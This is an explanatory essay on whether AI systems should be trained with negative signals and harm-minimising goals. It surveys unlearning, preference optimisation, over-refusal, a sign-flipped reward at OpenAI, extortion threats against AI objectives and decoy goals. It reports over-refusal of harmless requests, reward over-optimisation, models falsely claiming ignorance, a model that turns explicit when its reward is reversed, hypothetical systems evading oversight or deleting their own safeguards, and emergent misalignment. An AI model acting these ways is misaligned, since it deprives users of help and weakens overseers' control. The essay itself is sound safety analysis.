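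Performance also declined noticeably when training on mistakes alone continued for hundreds of steps. Keeping the correct attempts at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline, so a small positive signal seems to be enough to stabilise training.

The program that marks the answers needs the right answer to each problem to recognise a wrong one. The negative feedback therefore depends on a complete positive standard, and nobody has an equivalent answer key for harmlessness. These results give little support to the claim that harms are easier to specify than benefits.

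### Do penalties steer or only hold back?

A model trained only on penalties has to move towards something. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the penalties determine where it ends up. They took the finished model's answers as the endpoint, then checked whether each training update had moved the model closer to them.

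When training used only penalties, the updates consistently moved the model towards its final answers. The effect of penalties varied in methods that combine them with rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. On prompts like those in the training data, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the preferred answers, and the penalties had no clear direction. On related prompts from another collection, the penalties pushed the model away from its final answers at first and towards them later. In reinforcement learning, the penalties mostly worked against the rewards, which may have kept the model trying alternatives.

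So penalties can guide a model, but the effect seen in isolation doesn't necessarily carry over to the mixed methods that developers mostly use.

### Harmful answers as the only human examples

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) applied negative training to harmful answers. One reason they gave, much like Cheng's, was that people identify bad answers more easily than good ones. They also found that the "preferred" answers in existing datasets were often barely less harmful than the rejected ones, so a model trained to imitate the preferred answers may learn to be harmful.

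Their method, called D²O, uses only the answers that people labelled as harmful. Pushing those down with nothing to replace them can wreck a model, so Duan and colleagues also had the model write 11 answers of its own to each prompt. If *b* is the harmful answer and y₁ to y₁₁ are the model's own answers, training minimises

−log σ( (β/11) × Σ log [p(yᵢ) / p₀(yᵢ)] − α × log [p(b) / p₀(b)] )

where p₀ is the probability under the original model, α and β are weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model's own answers become likelier and when the harmful one becomes less likely. The model's own answers serve as an anchor that keeps it near ordinary, readable text.

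They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Separate reward models scored the answers for harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better), and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original:

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Push harmful answers down, no anchor (gradient ascent) | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
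| Imitate preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35% |
| DPO on one pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO on the full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

D²O produced the least harmful model and beat DPO even when DPO used many times more human labels. Like most of the other methods, it made the model somewhat less helpful.

The method depended more on its anchor, the model's own answers, than the name "negating negatives" suggests. Duan and colleagues gave the model various instructions, including moral ones, to make these answers varied and less harmful. Without the instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09, about 5% of the full method's improvement. Without the model's own answers, it fell to −0.91, about 40% of the improvement. A bad anchor was therefore worse than none, presumably because training reinforced the model's harmful habits.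 Human labellers gave only negative examples, but the instructions described what a good answer would be like.

A further test, on a different model, Phi-3-mini, separated the effects of good and bad examples. Adding answers that GPT-4o had checked for quality barely changed harmfulness, from −15.13 to −15.35, but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78. This fits Cheng's proposal to use negative feedback for safety and positive feedback for everything else, but it doesn't explain how a model trained only on harms would become helpful.

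### Unlearning without a floor

The clearest failures come from *unlearning*, in which developers try to remove particular information from a model, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen the information. Retraining from scratch without it would achieve this but is usually too expensive.

A cheap substitute is *gradient ascent*. Ordinary training raises the probability of each text in the training data, and gradient ascent runs this in reverse on the texts that the model should forget. For an unwanted answer *y* to a prompt *x*, it minimises

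log p(y | x)

When a model is trained to minimize the log-probability of an unwanted answer, the loss can keep falling without limit, even though the probability can't go below zero. Cutting the probability from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million, when the model would already almost never give the answer and there is little harm left to prevent.

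Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. Forgetting improved only briefly. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then declined drastically. Stopping at the right step would help, but that step varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

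Zhang and colleagues proposed a different loss, known as NPO. They started from DPO and dropped the preferred answer, which left

(2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ)

where *r* is the unwanted answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a positive constant. As *r* approaches zero, this loss approaches zero too, so it has a floor. Its gradient is the same as that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

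W = 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

With β = 1, the two methods compare as follows. The gradient ascent loss here is relative to its starting value:

| Probability compared with the start (r) | Gradient ascent loss | NPO loss | Weight on each NPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was, NPO gives it 2% of the weight that gradient ascent does. A smaller β makes this weight fall more slowly (with β = 0.1, it would still be 77% after the same drop in likelihood), and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

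Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO therefore slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and might only double it under NPO.

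NPO, too, worked best with positive examples, in this case data that the model was supposed to keep. On the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, this combination was the only method that produced meaningful forgetting while largely preserving general ability. Giving more weight to the kept data also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the kept data preserve the ordinary form of an answer, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as a model that had never heard of the author might.

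A newer method, *BLADE* (2026), comes closer to a true cessation goal. It trains a model to be uncertain about the next token of the unwanted text, but only up to a set level. Beyond that level the gradient is zero, so the objective is complete and stops changing the model. Without this limit, maximising uncertainty would keep changing the model even when it was already almost completely uncertain.

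### Too much forgetting, and too little

Later comparisons of unlearning methods show why the right amount of forgetting matters more than the largest amount. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods on TOFU. They scored forgetting, general usefulness and privacy, which measures how hard it is to tell that the model once trained on the data. These are some of their results, with a model that never saw the forgotten data for comparison:

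| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on kept data | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

A model that has never seen the data scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because it can guess some of the answers. Gradient ascent got nearly the maximum score by making the model perform far worse than one that had never seen the data. That damages privacy, since someone who finds a model strangely bad at one topic can infer that its developers tried to remove that topic. This is over-optimisation, because the forgetting score kept improving long after the model had passed the state the developers wanted. NPO overshot less and kept the model useful, but its privacy score was also poor.

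The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one low score pulls it down sharply, and Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores give quite different rankings. NPO does better in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which uses other measures. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* reports that NPO, SimNPO and a related method, AltPO, consistently produced the best forgetting on ordinary questions while general ability stayed fairly stable.

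Even unlearning that appears successful may be incomplete. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that NPO suppresses the exact wording of an unwanted answer while paraphrases of it remain likely. The squeezing effect predicts this, because a model that has learned a fact usually assigns high probability to several ways of stating it, and penalizing one sentence shifts its probability to the others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that apparent forgetting may be redistribution instead of removal.

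Adding a paraphrase to the list of bad answers only moves the probability to the next paraphrase. This is the same pattern as Arbital's "nearest unblocked strategy", but without an agent that searches for a way around the rule.

### Training a model to refuse

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can create a related problem, because penalizing one kind of answer can make the wrong alternative more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

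DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers in each pair, so it can improve while both become less likely. Suppose a model gives a good refusal with 50% probability, a clumsy refusal with 30% and a harmful answer with 20%, and DPO trains it to prefer the good refusal to the clumsy one. If the probabilities of the two refusals fall to 20% and 3%, the loss improves because the good refusal is now 6.7 times as likely as the clumsy one, up from 1.7 times. But the probability of the harmful answer has risen to 77%.

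Training can make a preferred answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. The risk is greatest when a model represents the two answers in similar ways, because pushing down the rejected answer also pushes down what they have in common. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented the loss of refusals. The training used preferred answers as well as rejected ones, so naming a good answer doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will give it.

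Training can also go wrong in the other direction. *Over-refusal* is a language model's refusal of a request that was in fact harmless. A nurse who asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller may get a lecture about overdoses, and a programmer who asks how to kill a process may get one about violence. A test of harmful requests alone can't reveal this, so measuring over-refusal requires a second set of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, along with a rule for what counts as a refusal. (A model that "answers" the nurse with nothing but warnings has arguably refused.)

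Both rates matter, and so does how common each kind of request is. Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 2,000 are harmless but alarming:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 95 of 100 | 600 of 2,000 |
| Lenient model | 90 of 100 | 100 of 2,000 |

The strict model refuses 5 more harmful requests and 500 more harmless ones. This might be worthwhile if the 5 harmful requests were for a biological weapon, but probably isn't if they were for rude jokes. An objective that counted only harmful answers would favor the strict model in both cases.

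Over-refusal probably arises partly because training on one prompt changes the answers to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, analyses this spillover through the first token of an answer. Earlier work had found that this token largely determines whether the rest of the answer is safe. A model that learns to open with "Sorry" when asked how to kill a neighbour may become more likely to do the same when asked how to kill a computer process.

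Unlearning has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models trained to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten authors also tended to give that answer to commonsense questions. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues that gradient ascent and NPO both make models falsely claim ignorance and lose general ability, even though neither method uses "I don't know" as a target. If so, NPO's better-behaved loss does not fully solve the problem. A model penalized for certain answers must still produce some answer, and claiming ignorance usually avoids the penalties.

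Duan and colleagues report that DPO's harmless answers were typically brief, whereas D²O's gave more informative explanations and friendlier suggestions while still rejecting unethical requests. They attribute the difference to the variety of the model's own answers during D²O training, which gave it ways to be harmless other than flatly refusing.

### Is Constitutional AI a list of prohibitions?

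Cheng cites the three main methods described here (training on mistakes, D²O and NPO) as evidence that negative signals are enough. He also cites Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Cheng describes these principles as primarily negative, because they tell the model not to be harmful, deceptive or invasive of privacy, and he thinks the method works because of this negative framing.

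That reading covers the criticism but not the revision. One of Cheng's examples is the yes-or-no question "Does this response contain instructions for making weapons?" Suppose a chemistry student asks why a certain mixture is explosive, and the model's first draft includes a recipe, so the critic's answer is yes. The model could then delete the draft, refuse with an apology, or explain the chemistry without the recipe. All three would pass the critic's check, but only the third helps the student. Writing it requires knowledge of what a good answer would be, so a revised answer provides positive information even when the principle behind it is a prohibition.

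The wording of the principles therefore doesn't determine what the model learns from them. If developers then train the model on its revisions, they are training it to imitate good answers, much as D²O did when it reinforced answers written under moral instructions. A principle that explained why weapon recipes are dangerous might help the reviser find the third answer, while under a bare ban, finding it would depend on the model's habits.

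Cheng also argues that Constitutional AI makes Anthropic's Claude models less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. This is weak evidence that negative wording reduces sycophancy, because the companies' models also differ in data, size and many other training details. A better test would be to train two copies of one model on the same principles, worded negatively for one ("do not deceive the user") and positively for the other ("tell the user the truth"), and compare the results.

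All three experimental methods also need something positive. The maths models had an answer key and a great deal of existing knowledge, D²O had its instructed answers, and NPO did best with data to preserve. Cheng can reply that the new feedback from humans or checkers can still be negative in all three. The results support this more modest claim, at least when the model is already capable and the training is short, but not his stronger claim that enough prohibitions leave only acceptable answers. NPO's paraphrases and the loss of refusals reported by Razin and colleagues both came from answers that the penalties hadn't ruled out.

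### A negative signal doesn't make a negative goal

These experiments mostly test how to train an AI system, not whether it should have the goal of reducing harm. A training signal determines how a model's weights change, but the finished model needn't contain a count of penalties or try to keep one low.

Zhu and colleagues' discussion of reward normalisation shows how little the sign of the signal can matter. A common method called GRPO takes a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which two are right:

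| Reward for right and wrong answers | Average | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | −0.5 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 0 and −1 (penalties only) | −0.75 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| +1 and 0 (rewards only) | 0.25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |

All three versions produce exactly the same training and so the same model. Whatever goals that model has, they can't depend on whether its developers thought of the signal as reward or punishment. (Training on wrong answers alone is different because it discards the right ones. Zhu and colleagues had to switch normalisation off for it, since every reward was then −1 and subtracting the average left nothing.)

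Suppose that after training on the nurses' penalties, the ward system chooses the nerve block almost every time. It might do so because it has learned to care about the patient, because nerve blocks are what doctors usually order in the texts it learned from, or because it has learned to avoid whatever nurses strike out. Each of these would produce the same behavior during training, but they might lead to very different behavior if the system later found a way to stop the nurses from seeing the schedules.

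The unlearning results are relevant to objectives because the training process is itself an optimiser. Gradient ascent used an objective with no limit, although the harm it targeted could only be reduced so far, and it destroyed the model's other abilities. NPO and *BLADE* changed only the objective, so that the pressure fades or stops as the harm disappears. This is direct evidence for the value of a goal that can be completed, but this optimiser only adjusts weights and can't plan, gather resources or take actions such as sedating a patient.

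Turner's question about learned prohibitions needs a different experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model with penalties for harmful plans and another with rewards for protecting patients, until both made the same choices on a simulated hospital ward. They could then give both copies new plans whose harm was delayed or hard to see, and count how often each copy identified the harm.

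## Sign errors and threats against a system that represents harm

A system has to recognise harmful plans to avoid them, and ranking plans by how little harm they do also identifies the most harmful ones. Suppose the ward system predicts the total pain score under each plan and carries out the plan with the lowest total. Treating the four milder cases would leave 8 points, and doing nothing would leave 20. The worst plan would bring all five patients to 10, for a total of 50. If a programmer's mistake makes the system choose the highest total instead, it will carry out that plan. It would need no new information to do so, because its information about drugs and rotas is as useful for causing pain as for relieving it.

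Minimising a harm is the same as maximising its negative, so one missing minus sign can make a system maximise the harm. People make the same kind of mistake in words. The website Reducing Suffering gives an example from 2016, when hackers sent a fake security warning to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide meant to reply that the email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the account. Either a correct reply or a string of random letters would have been harmless.

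### A reversed reward at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a sign error of this kind that occurred at OpenAI. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue excerpts from books in a cheerful style. Human labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained GPT-2 to raise the reward model's score, *r*.

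Training on the score alone would have led to over-optimisation. In a related experiment, an automatic classifier took the labellers' place and nothing else restrained the model. It ended up writing strings like "easily easily easily", which the classifier rated as 99.97% likely to be positive. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for unnatural text:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability the original model gave to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large when the model in training gives a high probability to text the original would rarely have produced.

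Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping all of R would have turned the penalty into a bonus, and the model would have done best by writing the least natural text it could, which is gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, so only *r* stayed reversed. (The paper doesn't print the faulty formula, but this reading fits its account.) Some invented figures show the difference:

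| Continuation | r | Penalty | As intended (r − penalty) | All of R reversed (−r + penalty) | Only r reversed (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | −4 | 2 | −6 | 6 | 2 |
| Random words | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

The cheerful sentence scores highest in the first version, the random words in the second and the explicit sentence in the third. The third version is roughly what happened. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests copying Toyota's Andon cord, so that any labeller could stop a training run that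 was going wrong.

The labellers' task had a positive goal, but the model still learned to produce one of the few harms that the instructions named. The penalty for unnatural text also made the outcome worse. It was meant to keep the model's output within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful, and it still did so when the model was being trained to get low scores.

The incident is weaker evidence about capable agents. Anyone who reads a few outputs will notice a sign error in training while the model is still learning. A reversed goal would be harder to catch if someone gave it to a system that was already very capable, since the system might behave well until nobody could switch it off.

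### Outcomes worse than extinction

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* covers the most extreme version of this mistake. It defines a *hyperexistential risk* as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Let V be a complete and correct description of what people value. An AI that maximises V would be wonderful, but it differs by only one sign from an AI that maximises −V, which would seek the worst possible future. The article recommends keeping an AI's design far enough from any design that would maximise −V that no single error could turn one into the other.

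The idea that some outcomes are worse than death is familiar in medicine. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, needing a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. These patients were mostly judging conditions they hadn't experienced, but some people do choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

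Arbital argues that designers can't keep an AI the same distance from causing extinction. Anything powerful enough to save the world could destroy it after a simple failure, and many different goals would lead an AI to kill everyone. The best designers can do is prevent the errors, just as the makers of a calculator make sure that 17 + 17 doesn't come out as −34. A future worse than extinction is a much smaller target, since an AI would have to pick it out specifically. Designers can therefore hope to stay well away from it, and Arbital argues that even a tiny chance of it is worth reducing.

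How tiny? Reducing Suffering offers a rough calculation. Suppose that without the system, the future would contain a fraction *s* of all the suffering that could possibly exist. A system that minimises suffering brings this to 0 if it works and to 1 if its sign is reversed, which happens with probability *p*. The expected fraction with the system is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so building the system reduces expected suffering only if *p* is less than *s*. On the ward, *s* is 20/50, and the system would be worth having unless a sign error was more than 40% likely. For the universe, the essay guesses that *s* might be one in a million, in which case a sign error with a probability of two in a million would be enough to make the system harmful on average.

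Harm's lower limit of zero is a disadvantage if the objective's sign is reversed, even though it makes harm look safe to minimise. If there is little suffering now, a working system can remove only a little, while a reversed one can add an enormous amount. A paperclip maximiser carries the opposite risk, because few paperclips exist compared with how many there could be, so reversing its sign would reduce their number only slightly.

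The calculation, which the essay itself calls simplistic, assumes that the system either works perfectly or fails as badly as possible. The essay also expresses hope that its sign-flip case is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory, sanity checks and independent teams writing the same objective would all make a reversal less likely. If those precautions work, *p* could be very small, but nobody has a good way to show that it is below one in a million.

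### Threats

Another agent can exploit the objective by making a threat, without the bad luck that a sign error requires. Suppose a hacker gains control of the ward's painkiller pumps and promises to leave them alone in return for the patients' medical records. If a system that minimises total pain believes the threat, it will hand over the records to prevent even a single point of pain, because privacy isn't in its objective. The hacker doesn't have to guess what to threaten, since the objective specifies what the system tries to prevent.

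Arbital makes the general point that if an AI knows V and isn't immune to extortion, the most effective threat against it is the worst outcome according to V. This gives others a reason to prepare that outcome. The AI must then either give in and lose whatever they demand, or refuse and risk them carrying out the threat.

Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails certain safety checks, but they warn against choosing the negative goal "reduce suffering". In a world with several superintelligent AIs, the others could create large amounts of suffering to force the AI with this goal to do what they wanted.

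Positive goals are also vulnerable to threats, since someone could threaten to make thriving patients miserable. But if the objective only counts thriving patients, the attacker can at most reduce the count to zero, whereas total suffering can keep rising for as long as the attacker can find or create more people to hurt. A prohibition that covers only the system's own acts is much less vulnerable than either objective, because someone else would be carrying out the threat.

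### Decoys

One proposed defence against both problems is to add something harmless that the system will treat as even worse. Arbital considers the objective

U = V + W

where W makes the worst possible event the existence of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless number written on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper. Anyone who wants to threaten the AI will threaten to write the number down.

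W has to keep decreasing with each additional sheet of paper. If only the first sheet counted, an AI with a reversed objective would write one sheet and then use all its remaining resources to minimise V.

Arbital argues that a self-modifying AI would delete W. The pieces of paper would be terrible under U, so the AI has a reason to look for what could cause them. They would appear only because U includes them, through a sign error or a threat, so the surest way to prevent them is to build a successor whose objective leaves them out. That successor would have no decoy, and V would again be exposed to sign errors and threats.

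A possible repair is to choose an event that nobody cares about but that would otherwise happen at least once. Deleting W would then let the event happen, so the AI has a reason to keep W. The weight is awkward to set because it has to be small enough that preventing the event doesn't dominate the AI's work, yet large enough that a reversed AI would rather cause the event than hurt people.

Baumann is more hopeful in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. He suggests that the AI could also value keeping its objective as it is, although he concedes that it isn't clear how to build in such a commitment. An agent that followed certain theories of rational choice wouldn't need one, because it would choose a whole policy in advance and could act as if the decoy mattered. Baumann's example of a decoy is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the decoy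 wouldn't interfere with anything else the AI did.

Baumann also mentions an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that needs no decoy. The designers pick two excellent outcomes, give one a value of 1 and the other −1, and give everything else zero. Under certain assumptions about which gambles are available, maximising and minimising this objective both lead to good outcomes. But the designers would have to describe both excellent outcomes completely, which negative goals were supposed to avoid.

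Decoys against threats have at least been tested experimentally. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an AI agent's owner. In their running example, a rival will spend $100 on adverts attacking the owner's business unless the owner leaves the local market. In the decoy version, the rival threatens to burn the $100 instead, which would do the owner no harm. The agent should be equally likely to give in to either threat, so that the rival loses nothing by switching to the harmless one.

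Two methods worked much better than telling the model about the decoy in its instructions. One fine-tuned the model on its own responses to the ordinary threats. The other used three separate prompts. The first checked for a decoy threat, the second rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and the third asked for a response to the rewritten version. The third prompt didn't mention the decoy, so the model couldn't reason that burning money was harmless. The two methods were about equally good at matching responses to decoy threats with responses to ordinary ones, but the three-prompt method had fewer side effects on other tasks.

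These results concern only how the threatened agent responds. For the decoy to work, the rival also has to believe that the agent cares about it, and the two threats have to be about equally attractive. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, counts private information as a main obstacle, because one side usually won't know how attractive each threat is. Even a perfect decoy wouldn't stop extortion, so the owner may still have to leave the market.

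### Leaving out the worst outcomes

Arbital instead recommends that early AI systems never represent fates worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign might then produce an AI that killed everyone, but that AI would have no description of anything worse to aim for. Arbital concludes that early systems shouldn't try to learn human values in general.

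One commenter on the page doubts that anyone could learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue. You learn whether someone values eating a cheeseburger by comparing it with not eating one, and whether they value being free of pain by comparing that with being in pain. An AI that learns the full scale of human preferences therefore also learns what people disvalue, even if its designers only talk about what people value.

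Another commenter points out that an AI that treats death and worse fates as equally bad will choose poorly between them. Suppose one treatment carries a 10% risk of a painless death and another a 9% risk of months of untreatable agony. The AI would pick the second because its risk is lower. It would also have no reason to help a dying patient who begged for an end to the pain. Arbital's design would leave such decisions to human operators, which seems right in a hospital but assumes that they have time to decide.

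It is probably too late to keep language models from representing harm, because they learn from text that describes cruelty at length. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, in which models that had learned to write flawed code also declared themselves to be Nazis. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, whose team made the discovery, compares it to finding a "dial" inside the models that controls how evil they are. If developers can turn that dial down, a mistake could also turn it up, and the dial was there before anyone gave the models a goal about harm.

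### Does negative wording matter?

Here are five objectives for a single patient. Higher scores are better, and a sign error makes the system seek the lowest:

| Objective | Well | Mild pain | Dead | Agony | What a reversed system seeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the pain score | 0 | −3 | 0 | −10 | Agony |
| Rate wellbeing from −10 to 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −10 | Agony |
| End the pain (1 if it has ended) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Any pain |
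| Avoid anything "bad" | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Death or agony |
| Count thriving patients | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything but thriving |

Only the first two single out agony, and one of them is a positive goal. With the other three, a reversed system might still cause agony if that was the easiest way to reach the lowest score, but it would gain nothing by making things worse than that score required. The risk of a sign error therefore depends mainly on how finely an objective distinguishes between bad outcomes, and only indirectly on whether it is worded negatively.

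The indirect effect is still considerable. A system with a minimising goal needs the detail, because it has to distinguish a pain score of 3 from a 10 to know whom to treat first. A cessation goal or a prohibition can use a much cruder test. So can a positive goal, but a system that only counted thriving patients would have no reason to relieve the pain of someone who was never going to thrive.
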